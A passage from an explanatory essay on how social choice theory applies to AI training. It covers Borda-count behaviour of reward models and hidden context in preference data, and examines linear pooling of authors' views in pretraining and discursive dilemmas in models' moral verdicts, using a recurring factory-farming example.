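The collective ranking is complete and transitive because it is based on numerical scores. The fit turns a Condorcet cycle into a tie. The small penalty on large scores ensures that the fit gives a result for every combination of rankings, so universal domain holds. No annotator is a dictator, because the loss weights all annotators' comparisons equally.

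The weak Pareto principle holds too. Suppose everyone prefers x to y. Anyone who ranks y above some third answer must also rank x above it, so x wins at least as often as y against every third answer. x also wins every comparison with y. Therefore x has a higher Borda count than y, and so a higher score.

The remaining condition is independence, which Arrow defines in terms of a change in how people rank an option, not the option's removal. The reward model fails this version too, because its scores follow Borda count. In the earlier example, A overtook B under Borda count once two people moved C to last place.

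Giving each answer a single score forces this kind of trade-off. On Saari's reading of the theorems, the trade-off looks reasonable because Borda count recovers some of the information that independence discards. Whether B beats C unanimously or narrowly does seem relevant to how good B is. But the quality of that information depends on which answers are compared, and nobody chooses those as carefully as a country chooses the candidates on a ballot. Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences, a problem better discussed with the remedies.

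### Why comparisons can't show strength of preference

A developer might accept Borda count if it at least approximated the average benefit of each answer across the population. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students lose information they need to pay for college.

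The problem isn't specific to Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. Their proof needs only two answers. Everyone gives A a value of 0, and people differ about B:

| | Value of B to half the people | Value of B to the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 |
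| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, half the people choose B. The data are the same, so any deterministic method must rank the answers the same way for both. But B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, so any ranking must be wrong for at least one of them, and a tie would be wrong for both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile among all the answers, then averages the percentiles across people. An annotator who finds an answer catastrophic and one who merely likes it least therefore lower its count by the same amount. This limits the influence of people with strong needs, as in the Pell Grant example, but it also limits the influence of fanatics. Anyone who doubts that strength of feeling can be compared between people won't see this as much of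 a loss.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under mild conditions, if each answer has an average value and people's valuations depart from it by independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. This noise model may be a fair description of annotators who are tired or in a hurry, but it is a poor one of annotators who disagree about whether animal suffering matters, since their valuations depart from the average in opposite directions depending on what the answer says.

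When one person makes the same comparison many times, their error rate can indicate how strong their preference is. Someone who slightly prefers A will choose B by mistake more often than someone who strongly prefers A. But when developers pool comparisons from many people, a 60–40 split could come from hesitation or from disagreement, as in the earlier example of 100 annotators.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, found a related limit that doesn't depend on disagreement among people. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. A single perfect labeller compares the results. The questions take the place of the voters, because different strategies work best on different questions.

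A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the model can't tell three questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. These values fit the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

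Strategy C is by far the best choice, but it never ranks first, and Borda count selects A. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why preference training is poor at teaching models to reason. Like strategy C, a model that keeps checking and correcting its own work is reliable on every problem but seldom has the most elegant solution to a given one.

Their main theorem is more general. For any pretrained model of this kind and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective on which the result falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training. Zhao and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for labellers whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, which answers an earlier suggestion that the right kind of noise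 might be enough. These worst-case results establish that bad objectives exist for every method, but don't estimate how often developers run into one.

### A test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory in two ways. The first test used artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number, while an option above 0.8 is equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. Every option is therefore worth its own number on average, so those above 0.8 are the best. But their Borda counts are only about as high as those of options between 0.35 and 0.45, because half the time they are worth nothing and lose to almost every other option. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed Borda count rather than the average values.

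The second test used a real dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators chose between two replies in a conversation. Half the comparisons were about which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half were about which was less harmful. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons is not given the question each annotator was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context", and the annotator's identity is another example.

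To measure its effect, they trained models that give each reply a range of possible scores, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. They then calculated the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between replies, and attributed the rest to hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone, but 0.53 for the combined set. A second version of the method, which divides the range of scores into ten categories, gave lower shares of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

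The researchers also took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and checked how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The model trained on helpfulness alone did so for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness alone for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful reply only about half the time, about as often as chance would.

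The figures date from 2023, and the reward models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The test also made the conflict sharper than in the original data. Because a model could infer the annotator's question from the type of prompt, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The test is good evidence that pooling two standards has a detectable effect on the data. It is weaker evidence about people with different moral views, who might disagree on fewer comparisons or in less regular ways.

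Later work has mostly been theoretical. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examined how the differences between elections and reward learning affect the classical theorems. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Shirali and colleagues showed in 2025 that pooled reward learning differs from averaging people's choice probabilities, and that the size of the difference depends on how widely their preferences are spread. Also in 2025, Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average utility a method can lose when annotators disagree. Zhao and colleagues credit them with the first explicit measure of this loss. Other researchers have studied what happens when the three assumptions behind the Borda result don't hold.

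### When the Borda result fails

Theorems about the same reward-learning loss function reach seemingly contradictory conclusions because they make different assumptions about the data and the scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several of them. Under one theorem, reward learning follows Borda count, which can rank another option above the Condorcet winner. Under another, it always ranks the Condorcet winner first. Under a third, it can reverse a unanimous preference.

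**Some pairs come up more often than others.** The derivation above assumed that every pair is compared equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a Condorcet cycle to show how unequal numbers of comparisons can change the ranking. If the data contain comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of C with A, the fit ranks A first. If a different pair is missing, a different answer ranks first.

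In practice, the pairs depend on what the language model tends to write. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, in which the model writes both answers itself after its first round of instruction training. Suppose it writes answer b with probability $q(b)$ and draws the two answers independently. The pair of a and b then gets a weight of $q(a)q(b)$ in the loss. The factor $q(a)$ cancels out of the condition for answer a, which becomes

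$$\sum_{b \neq a} q(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} q(b)\,p(a,b).$$

By the same argument as before, the scores now rank answers by how often each would beat a newly sampled answer, which is a weighted Borda count. The top answer can therefore change with how often the language model produces each answer, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. In the example with five annotators, B comes first if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers, and A comes first if C makes up less.

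Other sampling schemes don't give such a simple formula. If developers collect extra comparisons for pairs they find close or interesting, each pair's weight may not be a product of one factor per answer, and the scores need not follow any version of Borda count.

Annotation is expensive, so developers often have just one person judge each pair of answers. Xiao and colleagues analyse the case where every pair gets exactly one label. They prove that the fitted scores then satisfy Condorcet consistency, meaning that an answer that beats every other one ranks first. The scores also satisfy pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the scores reproduce it.

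Borda count lacks these properties, but the proof doesn't contradict the Borda result. With one label per pair, $p(a,b)$ is either 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins. An answer that beats every other one therefore has the highest count. If the labels form a ranking of n answers, the numbers of wins are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, so the scores follow the ranking. Borda count can rank another answer above a Condorcet winner only when some victories are larger than others, and a single label can't record the size of a victory.

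In this theorem, though, the "majority" for each pair is just the one annotator who happened to judge it. Suppose developers draw one of the five annotators at random to label each of three pairs. A, the answer that most of the annotators prefer, has a 36% chance of winning both its comparisons and coming first. There is a 40% chance that B comes first, and a 24% chance that the labels form a cycle, so that all three answers tie. The fit reproduces the labels faithfully in every case, but it usually fails to put A first.

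Xiao and colleagues' result seems to explain less than they suggest about why reward learning works well in practice despite its theoretical flaws. A reward model learns from many prompts at once and scores similar answers to similar prompts in similar ways. Thousands of single labels on questions about factory farming could therefore act much like vote shares on one question, and the sizes of the majorities would matter again. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. They propose a modified loss that counts majorities directly, one of the repairs considered later.

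To train an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT, OpenAI had each annotator rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt and the reward model can give each answer any score, the fitted scores reproduce that person's ranking. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this step because there is only one voter. Any combining of different people's preferences happens across prompts.

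**A reward model's form limits the scores it can give.** In an election, all the candidates are on the ballot, but a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes each score from features of the answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the model then means choosing only a few weights, and many rankings of the answers are impossible whatever their values.

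Ge and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the Bradley–Terry loss can violate the weak Pareto principle, as can many other loss functions, including most of the convex ones in common use. This holds even when every annotator gives a complete ranking and every pair comes up equally often.

Their proof uses six answers, and one can adapt it to factory farming. In this version, the answers differ in how firmly they condemn factory farming and how much evidence they offer. A 60% majority of annotators likes both condemnation and evidence, but gives evidence three times as much weight. The other 40% dislike condemnation and don't care about evidence.

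| Answer | Condemnation | Evidence | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| Firm, slightly softened | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Mild | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Mild, slightly softened | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, slightly softened | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers the last answer to the plain neutral one, but the last answer has the lower fitted score. The majority likes its extra bit of evidence, and the minority likes its slightly softer tone.

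The reversal comes from the fitted weights, which are about 0.22 for condemnation and 0.09 for evidence. In these data, the answers that condemn factory farming are nearly always the ones that offer evidence. The fit attributes most of the 60–40 split to a moderate preference for condemnation and little to evidence. Nobody in the population has these weights. When they are applied to the last two answers, the loss of condemnation lowers the score more than the gain in evidence raises it.

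This wouldn't happen if the fit could give each answer its own score. The softened neutral answer has a clearly higher Borda count than the plain one, because it beats the plain one every time and does equally well against the other four, so it would get the higher score. The earlier argument for the Pareto principle showed only that a unanimous preference leads to a higher Borda count. With fixed features, there may be no weights that produce the Borda ranking, and the weights that minimize the loss can then violate a small unanimous preference to fit larger disagreements better.

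The findings fit together as follows:

| Conditions | What the scores rank answers by | Does the population's Condorcet winner always come first? | Does a unanimous preference always survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scores, all pairs equally common | Borda count | No | Yes |
| Free scores, both answers drawn from a language model | Borda count, weighted by how common the rival answers are | No | Yes |
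| Free scores, one label per pair | Number of labels won | No, only an answer that wins all its labels | No, if the labels form a cycle |
| Weighted sum of fixed features | No simple count | No | No |

The "no" in the last column for single labels also reflects a different meaning of "unanimous". Xiao and colleagues call a preference unanimous if all the existing comparisons of a pair agree, which is always true when each pair has only one label. When three labels form a cycle, the fit gives all three answers the same score and so fails to respect three "unanimous" preferences. This is less alarming than the failure that Ge and colleagues found, where every person in the population holds the preference.

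Actual reward models fall between these cases. Their last layer computes a weighted sum of features, as Ge and colleagues assume, but training usually also adjusts the features, starting from those the model acquired in pretraining. The scores are therefore less constrained than they would be with fixed features, though a network that must score any answer to any prompt is never entirely unconstrained. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Researchers were still working on the violations in late 2026, for example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards that handles both real and artificial preference data and violates the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency less often than the standard fit.

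## How pretraining combines the statements of many authors

Unlike a reward model, a pretrained model doesn't have to rank anything. When authors contradict each other, its best prediction is an average of what they would write, which includes every view in proportion to the amount of text that expresses it.

### The best prediction is a weighted average

Suppose that all texts are equally long, that author i writes a share $w_i$ of them, and that $p_i(x)$ is the probability that a text by this author reads x. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to x, which is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in x. If there is so much text that chance doesn't matter, the average penalty per text is

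$$-\sum_i w_i \sum_x p_i(x)\log q(x) = -\sum_x \bar p(x)\log q(x), \qquad \bar p(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x).$$

The right-hand side depends on the authors only through the weighted average $\bar p$. One can split it into two parts:

$$-\sum_x \bar p(x)\log \bar p(x) \;+\; \sum_x \bar p(x)\log\frac{\bar p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Training can't change the first sum, which measures how unpredictable the texts are. The other sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if q equals $\bar p$. The ideal model therefore reproduces the weighted average of the authors' distributions, which statisticians call a linear pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents the people who wrote the training text as probability distributions and derives the linear pool from the same divergence.

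They contrast the linear pool with the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the authors' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. In a logarithmic pool, any author can veto a text by giving it zero probability. The linear pool has no veto, so a view that fills 1% of the training text keeps about 1% of the probability, however abhorrent the other authors find it.

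Drawing a whole text from the linear pool is equivalent to picking an author at random, with probability proportional to the author's weight, and having that author write it. Lee and colleagues call this a random dictatorship. It differs from the dictatorship in Arrow's theorem because each new draw can pick a different author.

### How context changes the weights

In use, a model usually has some text to go on, and this text is evidence about who is writing. If x is the context and y is the next token, the pooled prediction becomes

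$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,p_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

The prediction is still a weighted average, but each author's weight now depends on how likely that author was to write the context. This is Bayes' rule with the authors as the hypotheses.

Suppose critics and defenders of factory farming write equal amounts of text. After the words "factory farming is", critics write "wrong" 90% of the time and defenders 10%. If the context gives no clue about the writer, the best prediction gives "wrong" a probability of 50%. After a paragraph that critics are nine times as likely to write, the probability that the writer is a critic rises to 90%, and the probability of "wrong" rises to 82%. After a paragraph that defenders are nine times as likely to write, the probability of "wrong" falls to 18%.

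The same model can thus continue texts from either camp without resolving their disagreement. But a neutral-looking prompt doesn't make the model weight the camps by their share of the training data. "Is factory farming wrong?" is probably more common in debating forums and philosophy exercises than in agricultural manuals, so the prediction leans towards the views of people who write there.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) showed in *Learning to Learn a Language* that networks can learn this kind of inference. They trained a model on sequences from randomly generated artificial languages, with a new language for each sequence, so it could predict well only by working out the rules from the sequence so far. They then tested it on Wikipedia text in six real languages without further training. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte, the same as random guessing, but after a million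 bytes of context it needed only 0.9 to 2.4. Telling an activist from a farmer is a different task, but the ideal solution has the same form, with authors in place of languages.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

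### Text volume as voting weight

The average weights authors by how much text they write, so someone who writes ten times as much as another person has ten times the weight, and someone who never writes has none. Lee and colleagues point out that splitting an author into identical copies makes no difference if the copies share the original weight. A campaigner with ten accounts therefore gains influence only by writing more. Filtering out half of an author's pages removes about half of that author's weight.

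In the factory-farming example, Author 1 accepts the principle P, the description Q and the conclusion R. If the three authors write equal amounts of text, average support is 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for R. If Author 1 writes half of the text and the other two write a quarter each, support rises to 75% for P and Q and 50% for R, although no author's views have changed.

Weighting by volume can be useful when people write most about what they know best. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. For two experts, they proved that a model can outperform both only if each expert tends to write more on the questions where they are more often right. In their experiments, models trained on many such specialists reached high accuracy even when each specialist knew only a small fraction of the facts.

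If the weights don't depend on the subject, the average can't be more accurate than the best author, because its expected accuracy is the average of theirs. According to *Transcendence* (2024), even an idealised learner with unlimited data may be unable to beat its best source unless one modifies the distribution it has learned, for example by always picking the most probable answer. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When a model sampled answers with the probabilities it had learned, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as expected from a linear pool.

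How much people write probably does not track their moral insight in the same way. The people who write most about factory farming probably include campaigners and industry staff, who may write a lot because they have a lot at stake. Any errors they make are also unlikely to be independent.

### Why the average is coherent

Averaging avoids the contradiction that majority voting produced. If two propositions A and B can't both be true, each author's probability for "A or B" is the sum of that author's probabilities for A and for B. A weighted average of the authors' probabilities preserves this equation, so it also obeys the laws of probability, as long as each author's weight is the same for every proposition.

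With equal weights, the average gives P and Q a probability of 2/3 each and R a probability of 1/3. Someone who was sure that one of the three authors was right, but had no idea which, would have these same degrees of belief. They are consistent, because a person can be 2/3 confident of P and 2/3 confident of Q but only 1/3 confident of both. The contradiction returns if every probability above one half is counted as a yes and every probability below one half as a no.

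*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem from the early 1980s about combining people's probabilities. If there are more than two possible states of the world, the only rules that satisfy independence and adopt any probabilities that everyone shares are linear pools, which take a weighted average of the individual probabilities. A dictatorship is the extreme case in which one person has all the weight. For yes-or-no judgments on a strongly connected agenda, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy independence and unanimity.

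Dietrich and List also discuss the objection that linear pools can make two propositions depend on each other when no individual thinks they do. In the factory-farming example, each author is certain about P and Q, so learning one doesn't change their probability for the other. But in the average, learning P lowers the probability of Q from 2/3 to 1/2.

This is a defect if one wants a group's considered opinion, but a model needs it to predict text. Once a text has asserted P, Author 3 can't have written it, and one of the two remaining authors accepts Q. If the text then asserts Q, only Author 1 is left, and R becomes certain. A single text from the ideal model therefore never asserts P and Q and then denies R.

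Separate prompts are another matter, because each one can shift the weights. Suppose Author 2 is a philosopher who writes half of all the text about P, and Author 3 is a farming journalist who writes half of the text about Q. Author 1 writes a quarter of the text on every topic. The shares then come out as follows:

| Topic | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 | Support in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
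| P | 25%, accepts | 50%, accepts | 25%, rejects | 75% |
| Q | 25%, accepts | 25%, rejects | 50%, accepts | 75% |
| R | 25%, accepts | 37.5%, rejects | 37.5%, rejects | 25% |

Anyone who is 75% confident of P and 75% confident of Q must be at least 50% confident that both are true, so these numbers are incoherent. Dietrich and List warn of this problem for groups that want to give experts more weight in their own fields. The ideal model still has a coherent distribution over texts, but the probabilities it gives when asked about P, Q and R separately may not be coherent degrees of belief.

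### Training on contradictory text

Real networks only approximate the ideal solution, and they generalise from one text to another. If they could detect which side of a disagreement was right, they might shift from the average towards that side. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematical problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among the possible wrong ones.

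When each wrong solution contained a random error, the largest model in the main experiments, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. Smaller models did not favor it. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct solution received about 49%. In models with up to three billion parameters, the correct solution received 55% to 57% when the errors were random and 49% to 51% when they followed a single false rule.

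When the errors followed a rule, their frequency mattered a lot. If 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. These figures don't measure how much probability the false solution got.

Opposing moral views seem more like a consistent false rule than like random errors. People who defend factory farming tend to give the same few reasons, and a model can learn to predict them. If the result carries over, pretraining won't filter out a consistent moral view merely because it is mistaken, and a widely repeated one will have the advantage. Whether it carries over is quite uncertain, because arithmetic differs from ethics and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. Krestnikov also found an exception in which the false rule corrupted only the first multiplication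 in a solution. The correct solution got 56% against this rule, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Simulated societies of consistent authors

Krestnikov's experiments concern one answer at a time, but a discursive dilemma requires several connected propositions. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) created such a case by simulating 120 societies whose authors had consistent beliefs. They trained a new model on each society's texts and compared its answers with the authors' beliefs.

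The authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations. In Betz and Richardson's illustration, the names belong to tennis players, and every sentence says that one player is taller or shorter than another. Each author ranked some or all of the players by height and had no opinion about the rest. The language is therefore a version of the ranking agenda that leads to Arrow's theorem, and any inconsistencies that arise are Condorcet cycles among judgments.

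The societies had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who agreed in advance on the ranking of none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players. In half the societies, authors could write any comparison they believed. In the other half, they could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart in their own ranking, and left readers to infer the rest. Each of these 24 combinations had five societies.

Every society produced 101,000 short texts, with equal numbers from each author, so each group's share of the text matched its share of the authors. The authors stated only what they believed and often drew inferences, such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, a is taller than c". The models were versions of T5, which learns both by filling gaps in text and by continuing it. Betz and Richardson measured a model's degree of belief by hiding the relation between two names and taking the probability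 that the model gave to "taller".

They compared this number with the vote ratio, but they extended the definition to authors who didn't speak to a sentence and counted each of them as half a vote in favour. The match depended strongly on how many authors spoke:

| Share of authors who spoke to a sentence | Mean squared difference | Typical gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117–0.197 | 34–44 |
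| Up to a third | 0.055–0.162 | 23–40 |
| One third to two thirds | 0.038–0.122 | 19–35 |
| More than two thirds | 0.010–0.024 | 10–15 |

The last row supports the theory of averages, since the models' predictions were close to the vote ratio when most authors had made a statement. The other rows are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. If one of five authors states that a is taller than b and the others say nothing, the vote ratio is 60%, counting each silent author as half a vote. But the text contains only the statement that a is taller, so the ideal prediction is close to 100%, and the squared difference is 0.16. Part of the mismatch comes from counting silence as half a vote, which nothing in the text trains a model to do.

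For comparisons that no author had made, the vote ratio was 50% by definition, so the largest possible squared difference was 0.25. The models were therefore often confident about these comparisons. Some of this confidence may have been sensible inference from what the authors did write. Betz and Richardson also found that most models were overconfident overall, meaning that their probabilities were further from 50% than the vote ratios. The exceptions were models of societies with many authors who disagreed strongly.

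Betz and Richardson tested the models for inconsistency using triples of comparisons that can't all be true. Some models failed this test on as many as one triple in five. Across the 120 societies, the share of violations in the models correlated at 0.54 with the share in the vote ratios, so one accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models run into discursive dilemmas because they combine judgments sentence by sentence.

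The correlation makes this explanation plausible, but many others remain possible. Text from a society with more disagreement is also harder to learn from, which could make a model less consistent for reasons unrelated to voting. In one of Betz and Richardson's own examples of inconsistency, XLM-RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Authors hardly disagree about where these cities are, so the inconsistency probably has a cause other than a discursive dilemma.

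### What counts as an inconsistency

The consistency test is also stricter than probability theory. Take the three claims "a is taller than b", "b is taller than c" and "c is taller than a", and let $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$ be the model's degrees of belief in them, in increasing order. Betz and Richardson count a violation whenever

$$x_1 + x_2 > 1.$$

This condition comes from fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree. It follows from treating a conjunction as exactly as credible as its less credible part. The degree of belief that the two most credible claims are both true is then $x_2$. Because together they rule out the remaining claim, $x_2$ can't exceed $1 - x_1$, the degree of belief that the remaining claim is false.

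In probability theory, a conjunction can be much less probable than either part. The two most credible claims need a joint probability of only $x_2 + x_3 - 1$, so the beliefs are incoherent only if

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 2.$$

Here is how the two conditions classify some examples:

| Degrees of belief | Sum of the two lowest | Sum of all three | Fuzzy logic | Probability theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
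| 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | allowed | allowed |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | violation | allowed |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | violation | allowed |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | violation | violation |

Betz and Richardson use the combination of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to illustrate a violation, but a coherent person could have these degrees of belief. The same is true of 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which are the vote ratios in a three-person Condorcet cycle and the ratios for P, Q and "not R" in the factory-farming example. A model that averaged the authors' judgments perfectly would thus fail the fuzzy-logic test.

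If every author addresses all three claims, the vote ratios cannot violate the probability condition, because a consistent author accepts at most two of the claims. Any three beliefs that violate this condition also fail the fuzzy-logic test, since $x_3$ is at most 1. The figure of one triple in five is therefore an upper limit on the share that were incoherent under probability theory, and the true share could be much lower.

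The stricter fuzzy-logic test does catch every case where all three beliefs are above one half. In those cases, a model that turned each belief into a yes would contradict itself. The test is therefore a reasonable warning sign of a discursive dilemma, though it is a poor measure of whether the underlying probabilities make sense.

### Conclusions that authors leave unsaid

Vote ratios can be incoherent even by the more lenient standard of probability theory if authors don't say everything they believe. Suppose every author in a society ranks player a 40 places above player b in height, and b 40 places above player c. If authors can only compare players within 50 places of each other, they can all write that a is taller than b and that b is taller than c, but none can compare a with c. The two stated claims get vote ratios of 100%, and "c is taller than a" gets 50% because no one writes about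 it. At most two of these three claims can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The vote ratios add up to 2.5, so they are incoherent even though the authors agree on everything.

*Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives a similar example with probabilities. Exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. One person assigns them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, while another assigns 0.2 to X and 0.6 to Y and says nothing about Z. Averaging the available probabilities gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1. Pettigrew argues for first filling in the probabilities that people's stated opinions commit them to. The second person is committed to 0.2 for Z, so the average for Z becomes 0.35 and the three averages add up to 1.

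Training text comes with no such correction. Suppose Author 1 argues that causing suffering for mere pleasure is wrong (P) and that factory farming does this (Q), but leaves the conclusion (R) unstated because it is obvious. Everyone who writes explicitly about R now rejects it. Support in the text is 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and zero for R, which is incoherent. A model that only averaged explicit statements would count Author 1's argument as support for P and Q but not for R, the conclusion it was meant to establish.

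Moral writing may be especially prone to this, because people often convey a moral view by telling a story or describing an act without stating a verdict. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, call the resulting difficulty the "pragmatic dilemma". They argue that current training methods learn from how words occur together, whereas the moral point of a text often lies in what it implies, and that this mismatch is the main obstacle to moral reasoning that carries over to new cases. Their analysis suggests that counting explicit statements would be a poor way to survey moral opinion even if every author wrote the same amount, though it doesn't address aggregation itself.

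### Training a model on its own inferences

Models can also draw unstated conclusions, and Betz and Richardson used this ability to make their models more consistent. They had a model continue sentences to which it gave a high probability. The continuations often contained arguments because the authors' texts did. The researchers kept sentences from the continuations that the model rated most probable, hid the relation in each, and trained the model to fill it in. Each run had 600 such rounds.

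Violations of the fuzzy-logic test fell substantially, from about 15% of triples to less than 4% in societies with 15 authors, strong disagreement and the 50-place limit. When Betz and Richardson instead gave models the same amount of further training on texts by the original authors, there was no similar improvement. The models' probabilities changed most at the beginning and then settled down.

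Linear pooling may explain why training a model on its own texts makes its answers more consistent. When a model answers separate questions, it can draw on different authors each time. When it writes a longer text, its earlier sentences give more weight to authors who would agree with them, so its later sentences tend to be consistent with the earlier ones. Betz and Richardson found that generated sentences followed from earlier ones far more often than they contradicted them, and that a model sometimes wrote a sentence to which it gave a low probability when asked about it in isolation. Training on such sentences brings the isolated answers into line with the longer texts. The gains in consistency were larger where authors disagreed strongly or left conclusions unstated, which fits this explanation.

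Betz and Richardson compare the procedure to reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls proposed for justifying beliefs. A person using it adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a formal version for language models and links it, in theory and in experiments, to more accurate and truthful answers.

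The 2022 experiments can't establish such a link, because the simulated societies had no true ranking of the players for a model to discover. Betz and Richardson acknowledge this and leave open whether their results extend to natural language, where sentences are far more varied. In moral questions, it also matters which belief a model gives up to become more consistent. A model trained on the three authors' texts could give up P, Q or "not R". All three have equal support among the authors, so the outcome could depend on which sentences the model started from.

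## From degrees of belief to yes-or-no moral verdicts

A pretrained model's averaged probabilities can be coherent even when the majority judgments of the people who wrote its training text are not. The judgment-aggregation theorems don't apply to these probabilities, because the theorems concern acceptance, the step from a degree of belief to a yes or no. But people often ask chatbots for a yes or no, and then the model has to take that step.

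In the factory-farming example, the pooled probabilities were 2/3 for P (causing suffering for mere pleasure is wrong), 2/3 for Q (factory farming does this) and 1/3 for R (factory farming is wrong). A model that outputs yes for any claim with a probability above 1/2 therefore repeats the majority's contradiction.

### How choosing an answer acts as a vote

The simplest way to get an answer from a model is to pick the most probable one. If each author would give a definite yes or no, the pooled probability of "yes" is the share of the text written by authors who would say yes. The most probable answer is then the majority's answer, with each author's vote weighted by how much they write. With more than two possible answers, the most probable answer is the one with the largest share.

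Chatbots more often sample their answers at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they favor the more likely ones. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power of 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A yes-or-no answer with a probability of 2/3 comes up 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, 80% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.2. *Transcendence* therefore describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts who produced the training data. The vote can cancel out the experts' individual mistakes, but on connected propositions it can also produce a discursive dilemma.

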